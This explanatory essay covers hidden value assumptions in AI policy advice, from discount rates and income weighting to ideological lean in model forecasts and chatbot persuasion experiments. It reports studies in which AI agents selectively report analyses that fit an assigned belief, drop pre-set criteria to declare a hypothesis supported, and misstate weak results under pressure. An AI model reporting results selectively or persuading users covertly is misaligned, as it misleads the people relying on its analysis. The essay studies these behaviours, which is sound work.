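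An assistant can make a value judgment for a user through how it reports its estimates. Suppose a user cares most about low-paid workers and asks about a higher minimum wage. In a hypothetical town with 100 such workers, the best estimate is that 95 would each gain $3,000 a year and five would lose jobs that pay $25,000 a year. The net gain is 95 × $3,000 − 5 × $25,000 = $160,000 a year. Each of these numbers can be defended as an estimate of fact, but an assistant that reports only the total has decided for the user that many small gains outweigh a few large losses. Reporting the gains and losses separately lets the user make that decision.

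## Which hidden assumptions shape AI policy advice?

An assistant that reports only the net gain from a minimum wage has made one value judgement for its user, and most policy questions involve several. Suppose a user asks whether her city should build a tram line. The answer depends partly on values, such as how much weight the assistant gives to people who will ride the tram in 2070 compared with shopkeepers who lose customers during construction. It also depends on causal beliefs, such as whether a tram would persuade people to leave their cars at home, and on framing, meaning which outcomes the assistant discusses at all. If the answer never mentions that rents may rise along the route, the user may not consider it. All three affect even a two-sentence answer, and an assistant that analyses raw data makes further choices along the way.

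### How much the future counts

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. With a discount rate of *r* per year, a benefit of *B* in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today. Suppose a flood barrier costs 100 million now and prevents 300 million of damage in 50 years. The value of that benefit today is

at 1.4%: 300/1.014⁵⁰ = 300/2.00 ≈ 150 million
at 3%: 300/1.03⁵⁰ = 300/4.38 ≈ 68 million

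The barrier is well worth its cost at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The break-even rate is about 2.2%, so an assistant that advises against the barrier on these figures has assumed a higher rate, even if it doesn't mention one.

Both rates have respectable backers. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used about 1.4%, and American agencies long used 3% as one of their standard rates. Economists often build the rate from three parts:

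discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* is how much less people's welfare counts simply because they live later, *g* is the expected growth of incomes, and *η* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The Stern Review used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. Raising *η* to 2 gives a rate of 2.7%, which cuts the value of the barrier's benefit to about 79 million and reverses the conclusion. The discount rate combines value judgements with a forecast, so two people who care equally about future generations can disagree about the barrier because one expects those generations to be much richer.

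### Whose gains count

The same *η* also applies to people alive today. Suppose a tax reform gives 100 to someone who earns 20,000 and takes 150 from someone who earns 80,000. If all money counts equally (*η* = 0), the reform has a net loss of 50 and fails. If money counts in inverse proportion to income (*η* = 1), each unit of the poorer person's money counts four times as much as the richer person's, and the reform passes with a net gain of 4 × 100 − 150 = 250. For any *η*, the poorer person's money counts 4 to the power *η* times as much, so the reform passes whenever *η* is above about 0.29.

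An assistant can easily apply *η* inconsistently. If it uses the Stern Review's 1.4% discount rate for the flood barrier and then adds up the tax reform's gains and losses without weighting them by income, it has set *η* to 1 between generations and to 0 within one. A user who sees only the two conclusions can't detect the inconsistency.

### Measuring a model's values with forced choices

Researchers have tried to measure such weights directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome *x* an average score *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen so that

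probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time. When one set of scores also predicts choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent, in the sense that they fit a single ranking. The largest models came closest to this. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models had similar preferences, which placed them together on the left.

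Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o appeared to treat about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. To calculate this, they fitted a curve, *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, to the scores for saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (gap in *b*)/*a*. A gap of 2.3 with *a* = 1 gives a rate of ten to one, but so does a gap of 0.23 with *a* = 0.1. A high rate may therefore mean that the model barely responds to the number of lives, rather than that it values the two nationalities very differently.

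GPT-4o did not discount future money at a constant rate either. When choosing between $1,000 now and other sums after one to 60 months, it discounted steeply over short delays and more gradually over longer ones, as people tend to do.

Critics doubt that forced choices show what a model values in other settings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated *Utility Engineering*'s comparison of countries with different answer scales, and a ranking emerged when models could not give a neutral answer. The paper concludes that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that the rankings of seven newer models correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices, and 92.1% of those about policy. But it also reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. A model can answer a forced-choice test very consistently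 without using the same ranking when a user asks for advice.

### What moves a model's support for a policy

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) used a task closer to real policy advice. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker and scored a proposal from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each prompt described one of five kinds of policy, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform, and gave forecasts for seven outcomes. Each forecast had two possible levels, giving 128 combinations, and testing each combination 100 times for all five policies produced 64,000 answers. Because the prompts supplied the forecasts, the scores mostly reflect how the model weighs outcomes rather than its own predictions of a policy's effects.

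| Outcome | Levels compared | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | High, or near 5% | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution rise, or fall | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini index rises by 2 points, or falls by 2 | −14.3 |
| Financial risk | Bank stress more likely, or system stable | −12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP, or below 60% | −9.0 |
| Inflation | 5%, or near 2% | −7.1 |
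| Growth | 2 points above forecast, or 0.5 above | +2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans left because it reacts strongly to unemployment, inequality and the environment, and weakly to growth. But the size of each effect depends on how far apart the tested levels are. The two growth levels differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so the score rose by 2.9/1.5 ≈ 2 for each point of growth. The inflation levels differ by three points, which gives 7.1/3 ≈ 2.4 for each point of inflation. The effects per point are almost equal, although the table makes the effect of inflation look more than twice as large.

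Both growth forecasts were also improvements, so the model never evaluated a policy that would shrink the economy. If the lower level had been two points below the forecast, and the score had kept changing at the same rate, growth would have changed the score by about eight points. The inequality levels are four Gini points apart, which is a very large difference over two years. Conservative finance ministers might also react more strongly to that than to 1.5 points of growth. Chupilkin did not test people on the same scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whether they would react that way.

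The weights also changed with the subject. High inflation lowered a proposal's score by 12.9 points when the decision concerned interest rates and by between five and six points otherwise, which is roughly what an economist would want. Four other models, all now several generations old, scored the fiscal stimulus. Unemployment had the largest effect on each model's scores, ranging from 12 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

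### Errors that lean one way

People asking about a policy rarely provide forecasts of its effects, so an assistant has to make its own. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict effects more reliably when the true answer favors one side. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals about whether one thing raised or lowered another. Without seeing the results, four models predicted what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, as they would on whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring.

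The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 cases. Twenty models read a description of each setting and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. Seventeen were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The average accuracy gap was 8.5 percentage points for the 13 closed models and 14.2 points for the seven open ones, which anyone can download. Two Claude models had a small gap in the opposite direction (0.9 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3 for Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash had almost none. The gap was widest on healthcare, at 20 points, and was only one point on trade.

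Difficulty seems to explain little of the gap between findings that favoured intervention and those that favoured markets, provided that a language model can judge how hard a finding is to predict. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then matched findings from the two sides by topic and rating. For example, if 30 healthcare findings rated 4 favoured intervention and 20 favoured markets, they kept the 20 and drew 20 of the 30 at random. This left 352 findings on each side and reduced the average gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

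The answer key itself is a bigger problem. Of the 878 findings, 57.7% favour intervention, and a forecaster with no political views who had noticed this would lean the same way when unsure. Suppose such a forecaster knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing intervention 57.7% of the time. Its accuracy would be

when the evidence favours intervention: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4%
when the evidence favours markets: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6%

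The 20 models averaged 70.3% and 59.8%. Such guessing could therefore produce the whole average gap, though the calculation leaves out predictions that matched neither side. Guessing does not explain why Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the other way, or why further training widened the gap in two Qwen models (from 9.9 to 20.3 points in the smaller one). Training evidently has some influence beyond what the models learn from the economics literature.

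It is harder to say whether the lean in the answer key is itself a bias. Interventions may work as their supporters expect more often than not, in which case a model that leans towards them is forecasting sensibly. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the questions economists study and the results journals publish may give a lopsided picture. The model would then pass on a bias that its user would probably take for a summary of the evidence. The newest models in the study tended to show the smallest gaps.

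### When a policy has a surprising effect

Some policies have the opposite effect to the one most people expect. When Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into a service they could buy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies with published results, including the daycare fine, and collected 8,000 answers by using five versions of the prompt and repeating each ten times.

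GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. Accuracy was lowest on the daycare fines (39% across all models and prompts) and American laws that let people carry concealed handguns (38%). The answer marked correct is that those laws increased violent crime, though researchers still dispute this. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 27 points for obvious effects but only 14 for counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models' first intuition still influences their reasoning.

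Intuition may not be the main problem. Fourteen cases were yes-or-no questions to which the answer was always no, and the models got nearly all of them right. On the other 26, they did about as well on counter-intuitive effects (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). Those 26 also asked what would have happened *without* the policy. The fines had increased lateness, so the correct answer was "decrease". A model that knew this but overlooked the "without" would have answered "increase" and been marked wrong.

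He classified the cases and had three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine check the labels by predicting the results. They agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. An effect that surprises one informed person can therefore seem obvious to another. The three were between 63% and 65% accurate, and GPT-5.2 was far more accurate, which suggests that capable models can learn many surprising results.

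A user's question can also introduce a false belief. When the prompt mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference, overall accuracy fell from 80.8% to 57.1%. Telling the model it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 68.6%, partly because it then answered "no significant change" too often.

### What the answer leaves out

In Chupilkin's experiment, the prompt listed the outcomes that mattered, but an assistant answering an open question has to choose them itself. US federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, which gives researchers a record of what people choose to raise. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) had models comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the models' comments with what people had written.

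The models and people raised different kinds of concern. Among GPT-5 mini's points, 60.3% were about procedure, compared with 15.7% of people's. Only 4.5% were about what is right or fair, compared with 26.6%, and 0.8% drew on experience, compared with 5.8%. About 5% of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's, and GPT-5 mini mostly suggested amendments. Someone who asked GPT-5 mini what was wrong with a rule would get a competent list of drafting problems but might never learn that many people considered the rule unjust.

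These omissions affect some groups more than others. About three quarters of labour unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' points. When GPT-5 mini and a union addressed the same matter, they took the same side 48% of the time, compared with 65% for government commenters. Most of the models agreed with unions least, and asking them to write from particular groups' standpoints changed this by only a few percentage points. Other people also disagreed with unions fairly often, so part of the difference reflects how unpopular the unions' positions were. An even-handedness test, which compares a model's answers to mirrored requests from opposing political sides, could miss the problem if both answers left out safety.

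The categories in a prompt can shape an answer just as strongly. For *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15%, although the researchers put the real share at 40% to 45%. They gave housing about four times its usual share. Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek made the most similar choices, so the models' countries of origin do not explain the differences.

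But the prompts mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and shortages in German cities, and GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, close to the 8.3% each area would get if the budget were split equally among all twelve. The comparison with real budgets is also uneven, because the reference shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to between 85% and 102%. That leaves little or nothing for education, justice and the environment, which the models also had to fund. Even so, a gap of 25 points is too large to dismiss. The models seem to have allocated the budget from scratch, whereas a real government has already promised pensions to people who planned their lives around them.

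### Assumptions in an operator's instructions

An operator, the company or person that sets up a model for others to use, can add assumptions through its standing instructions to the model. Andrew Hall tried this with shareholder votes. Many investment funds follow the advice of proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote on thousands of company proposals a year. Critics accuse the two largest, ISS and Glass Lewis, of ideological bias, and JPMorgan reportedly plans to replace them with an AI system for votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets.

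In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes writing ISS's principles into the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 and giving it 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. But small changes of wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the rate. With only 35 proposals, each is worth almost three percentage points, so a noticeable change may involve only a few votes. Hall also seems to have refined the instructions on the same proposals he used to measure agreement, in which case the best rate would overstate agreement on new proposals.

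The experiment still shows that replacing a human adviser with a model does not remove ideology from the advice. Somebody has to choose the principles, and a saver whose fund uses the system would not normally see the instructions or the votes that different wording would have changed.

### A tool that publishes its weights

Operators could publish these choices. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tool that scores how strongly AI bills deal with five subjects: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Each subject has several components with published weights. For example, testing requirements count for 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection for 10%.

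Suppose bill A scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblowers, bill B scores 50 and 90, and the two are equal on everything else. With the published weights of 25% for testing and 10% for whistleblowers, A gets 0.25 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 22 points from these two components and B gets 0.25 × 50 + 0.10 × 90 = 21.5, so A ranks higher. If the weights were 20% and 15%, B would rank higher, with 23.5 points to A's 19.

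Weights can have even larger effects when a system recommends policies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a simulation that balances harm reduction, cost and the public's priorities. It recommended only one or two fairly cheap measures when all three had equal weight, but a large number that would have been too expensive to carry out when cost had no weight.

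Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their own values also influenced other choices. They chose the five subjects and left out others, such as the environment and labour rights, and they scored the wording of a law rather than its effects. The tool detects whether a bill discusses a topic but not what the bill does about it, so a law that weakened protection for whistleblowers could still score highly on that component.

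Carvão and colleagues also gave the same scoring scheme to six commercial models. On the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which aims to limit the power of large online platforms, their own tool gave 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave 100 for competition, but 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy. The researchers argue that the commercial models overlook a law's secondary aims. But they acknowledge that their own method of comparing texts tends to push scores towards the middle, so the right scores may be somewhere between the two sets.

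Publishing the weights lets users object to them, but doesn't make it easy. The experts Carvão and colleagues interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. Because the code is public, users can instead change a weight and see whether the ranking of two bills changes. An assistant could do something similar in conversation by telling its user that the flood barrier is worth building at any discount rate below about 2.2%.

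## Can AI analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same data without error?

The flood barrier example depends on one contested number, but answering a question with real data involves many more choices. Suppose a user asks whether immigration makes people less willing to support the welfare state, and the assistant analyses a survey to answer. In one 2026 experiment, AI agents given the same data on that question reached opposite conclusions, and reviewers accepted most of the analyses. In another, agents with the same data mostly agreed. The difference seems to depend largely on whether an agent tries many analyses but reports only one.

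### The choices in every analysis

Researchers often study this question with the International Social Survey Programme, which has asked people in dozens of countries whether the government should provide things like jobs, housing and healthcare. An analyst has to choose which countries to include. Long-established rich democracies are easier to compare with each other, but adding Eastern Europe gives a broader picture. The analyst also has to choose how to measure immigration. The share of residents born abroad reflects decades of immigration, while the number of new arrivals may be closer to what voters notice.

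Deciding what to adjust for can reverse the answer. Take two invented countries:

| | Immigrant share, 2006 and 2016 | Support for welfare, 2006 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5%, then 10% | 60%, then 58% |
| Country B | 15%, then 20% | 72%, then 70% |

A straight line fitted through all four points rises by 0.88 points of support for each extra point of immigration, because B has more immigrants and more support. If the analyst compares each country only with its own past, support falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of immigration. A competent researcher could defend either method. An analyst using the first might mistake the effect of B's strong trade unions for an effect of immigration. An analyst using the second avoids that mistake but might attribute to immigration the effect of something else that happened between 2006 and 2016, such as a financial crisis.

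Three sets of countries, two measures of immigration, seven outcomes (six survey questions and their average) and two ways of comparing countries already give 3 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 84 analyses. In a multiverse analysis, analysts run many defensible versions like these to see how much the conclusion depends on the choices.

Human researchers disagree for the same reasons. In 2018, a project led by Raphael Silberzahn asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Using the same data, 20 teams found significant evidence that they were and nine did not. A later project gave many teams the immigration question. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined 158 of that project's researchers, in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration policy before starting. Teams that favoured immigration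 tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that other participants rated the methods of teams with strong views lower, so weaker methods may explain some of the disagreement.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether AI agents would split in the same way. They told each agent that it was a scientist who wanted either much tougher or much looser immigration laws, and asked it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. In each of ten rounds, the agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. The researchers ran 20 agents on each side, all using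 Claude Sonnet 4.6. They repeated the experiment with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

On immigration, the pro-immigration agents' average estimate was 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents'. That is a difference of two percentage points in the estimated change in support for welfare for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Human teams with opposing views differed by 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of that gap. Opposing agents also reached different conclusions on the other three questions.

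The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with people's attitudes. The two sides' estimates still differed by 0.008, so analytical choices can create disagreement even when the data contain no effect.

The evidence for an ideological gap is weaker for human researchers than for the AI agents. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, found that a coding error had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideological pattern. When they corrected the error, the human gap was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply disputing the robustness of that check. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the agents showed a bias that the human data do not clearly contain.

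### Searching and then selecting

In the first round, agents on opposite sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they explored, partly because they reacted differently to the same evidence. Two agents ran simple models and both found a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent objected that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and planned to look at changes within countries instead. That objection is reasonable, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will tend to keep searching until it finds a welcome one.

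The agents also favoured measures that suited their side. After allowing for other choices, models based on new arrivals had about five times the odds of a positive result. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using these models. Models based on the share of foreign-born residents usually gave negative results, and the anti-immigration agents used those more often.

Agents then widened the gap when they chose a final model to report. On all four questions, the reported result fitted the agent's assigned belief better than its average model in the tenth round did. Agents could choose from models with both negative and positive estimates. Of the 4,392 models that passed review, including some from agents with no stated belief, 71% gave a negative estimate, so a typical set of 100 would contain about 29 positive ones.

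### Whether reviewers would notice

Miao and colleagues had a different model, GPT-5.4, review all 160 final reports for serious errors in method. It passed 137 of them (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides of any question. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

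These figures don't mean that the analyses were free of mistakes. Reviewers read a summary of the method rather than the code, and the question was whether a competent researcher could defend it. The human reviewers also often disagreed with each other. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If it passed 86% of that sample too, two unrelated reviewers with the same pass rates would agree about as often:

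0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 70%

The AI review is therefore weak evidence that any particular analysis is sound. The human review better supports the main conclusion, that most of these analyses looked acceptable to experts even though they gave opposite answers. Someone who received only one report would have little chance of spotting the problem.

### How unusual is the reported result?

A reader could learn more by comparing the reported result with those of other reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, to measure this. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would produce a result this extreme if there were no effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would do so:

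*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

Suppose 15 of 1,000 sampled analyses give an estimate at least as negative as the reported one. Then *m* = 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. The doubling allows for equally unusual results in the positive direction. If the spread is symmetrical, 30 of the 1,000 analyses would be at least as extreme as the reported one.

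The researchers estimate *m* with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with opposing beliefs and agents with no stated belief analyse the data many times, the system records every model they try, and a reviewer discards models with serious errors. This procedure produced the 4,392 models for the immigration question for about $100. The middle 95% of their estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the 95% confidence interval from one analysis, so a report that gave only that interval, the usual margin of error, would greatly understate the uncertainty.

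The researchers then calculated *m* for 897 analyses by human teams. If the teams had picked analyses at random from the same range as the agents, 5% would have had an *m* below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Human teams would produce this pattern if they tried several analyses and tended to report the striking ones.

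Selection isn't the only possible explanation. The agents' models had to pass review, and another agent corrected some of their uncertainty calculations, but the human analyses did not go through this process. The researchers measured extremeness by dividing each estimate by its standard error, so a human team that understated its uncertainty would look extreme even if it had run only one model. The human teams also used some kinds of models that the agents never tried. And an unusual analysis can be the best one, for example if its author noticed a flaw in the data that everyone else missed.

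### Who decides which analyses count?

The m-value also depends on how often the agents use each method. In the example above, suppose the 15 extreme results all came from the 50 analyses that used new arrivals, so 30% of those analyses were extreme. If the agents had used new arrivals in 500 of the 1,000 analyses, the same 30% would have produced 150 extreme results, and *m* would have been 0.30. The reported result would then have looked ordinary rather than rare, even though the data were the same.

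For this reason, *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) does not treat the share of analyses that reach a result as a probability. The simplest version of its approach reports the range from the lowest result to the highest. Repeating a popular method cannot change that range, but one unusual analysis can widen it, so someone still has to decide which analyses to include.

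Deciding which analytic choices are valid can determine the result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had one agent list the possible choices behind each of ten published studies and another rate their validity before any agent had calculated results, so the results could not influence the ratings. In three of the ten studies, the rater rejected the choice behind the paper's main finding. In seven, 30% or fewer of the approved versions kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. Another rater might have been more lenient. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) also relies on a single AI rater and acknowledges that the effect of using a different one is unknown.

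### Why other agents agreed

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each 20 times. The agents tried at least as wide a variety of methods as human teams, and their estimates were mostly similar to the humans'. When the researchers said they believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies, the agents used different methods, but their average estimates did not change.

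This need not contradict Miao's results, because the two experiments measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that each agent ran, so a biased choice of one model would barely have affected their estimates. They also compared agents opposed to immigration with neutral ones rather than with agents in favour, which would make any gap smaller. Miao's agents also began with almost no gap, but they had ten rounds to react to their results, with a reminder of their belief each time.

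Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar contrast between holding a belief and searching for support. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including one on whether Americans who watch more TV news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. An AI auditor passed 67% of the runs, and even the runs that passed included opposite findings on the direction of the TV effect. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents told to search hard for support found it more often than sceptical ones, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected many of the aggressive searches, which reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

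A user who mentions a political opinion once may not change the results much, but one who keeps asking for new analyses until the answer looks right could change them a lot. An agent told to refine its own work over many rounds could do the same without the user's involvement.

Agreement between agents can also mislead. In another experiment, Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents six questions about the same stock market data. The agents disagreed, but they used a narrower range of methods than human teams do. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of their answers, but it shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The researchers attribute this mainly to imitation. In Alizadeh's study, only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of human teams. Someone who asked the same assistant ten times might get similar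 answers that all left out the same countries.

### When only the description changes

Bias can also enter after the calculations are finished. Alizadeh and colleagues told some agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's estimates stayed much the same, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its reports, up from 10%. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%.

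Claude Code mostly did this by no longer stating in advance what would count as support. A typical rule required at least four of the six survey questions to show a significant negative effect. Under the neutral instructions, the agent quoted a rule it had set beforehand in ten of the 20 conclusions, but it did so in only two when told to look for support. Without a rule, an agent can describe mixed results as support without changing any numbers.

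In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model a finished summary of a study's results, so it had no analysis to do, and asked it to explain the results in one of four ways. Another model compared each of the 480 explanations with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the explanation got the substance wrong.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Told to find weaknesses | Told to find support |
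|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a small study | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The 100% figure mostly reflects the model telling users that the small study had shown there was no effect, when the study was too small to tell, rather than inventing positive findings. The 97% figure may partly reflect strict marking, because the prompt asked only for weaknesses and some of the model's doubts, such as those about sample size, would be fair in moderation. Tone changed much more often than substance. When told to find weaknesses, the model shifted its tone in 83% to 100% of its explanations, whatever the data showed.

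A user who asks for the "brutal" truth about a policy evaluation may therefore end up doubting a solid result. Asking neutrally is an easy precaution, but it can't correct bias introduced earlier in the analysis.

### What a user could see instead

An assistant could report the spread of results along with the choices that most affect them. For the immigration question, it might say that about seven in ten acceptable analyses found a negative effect, that most estimates were small, and that counting new arrivals instead of foreign-born residents often reversed the answer. It should add that seven in ten is the share of analyses, not the probability that immigration reduces support. Bertran and colleagues also recommend that analysts publish their exact prompts, so readers can see whether someone asked for a particular answer.

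Sometimes a single choice explains nearly all the disagreement. When Gao and Xiao's agents estimated how fast trading volume had grown, the middle half of their answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Among agents that measured volume the same way, whether in shares or in dollars, the span was never more than 0.25 points. An assistant could explain such a choice in one sentence, but it would need to run the analysis more than once to find it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends many runs because the same request can lead to different conclusions, sometimes for reasons as minor as how a program orders tied records.

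In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) present a tool that finds the important choices among hundreds of analyses by extracting them from the analysts' code and reports. In 223 analyses of the red-card question, 204 of them by AI, it found 317 points where analysts could make different choices. Only 17 were both common and seriously contested. To measure how contested a choice is, the tool squares the share of analyses that took each option, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. If every analysis faces a choice and they split 90 to 10, the result is 1/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2, below the tool's threshold of 1.5. A 60 to 40 split gives 1/(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 1.9, which passes.

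About 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared only in the code, not in the written report, so even a careful reader of the report would have missed them. The tool shows which choices affect the outcome but hides which result each option favours, to discourage people from choosing a method for its conclusion. That suits a reviewer, who should judge the methods on their merits, but a voter who wants to know why two analyses of a tax plan disagree would need that information. Nobody has yet tested the tool with outside users. Its map of the choices is also inexact. When the researchers repeated one stage on identical input, the number of choice points varied between about 281 and 317.

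The same approach can work for questions with no dataset. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that presents the assumptions, values and framings behind an answer as choices the user can change. The tenant deciding on rent control might use such a system to specify whether she cares more about keeping her flat or finding another, and whether she expects landlords to respond by renting out fewer homes. By changing one answer at a time, she could see which choices led to different recommendations.

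Fifteen people tried the system for philosophy, poetry or drafting guidelines on how an AI should answer sensitive requests, and said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. They all used it after a more conventional method, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking about the task a second time. None of them used it to decide how to vote. The system also needs someone to define a complete and fair set of options, which Ye and colleagues did with an expert in each field. On rent control, a tenants' union and a landlords' association might not accept the same expert.

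## How far can AI assistants shift users' political views?

Most people who ask an AI assistant a political question don't see the choices behind the answer, which makes it harder to reject the ones they disagree with, and the answer itself may change what they want. In experiments, a single conversation with an assistant instructed to persuade has moved opinions on political issues by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Assistants with a hidden slant, and even one with no political instructions, have also shifted opinions. But the effects fade, and when researchers hid the persuasion in eight weeks of everyday use, it shifted opinions about a tenth as much as one open attempt.

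### Assistants told to persuade

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how far chatbots instructed to argue for one side can shift people's political views. In the larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*), 76,977 British adults each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. On average, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

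Some models and methods were more persuasive than others. The table shows how many points various changes added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
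| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's opinion most. It made a small version of Llama about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so building an effective persuader does not require a large company's resources. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added very little. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

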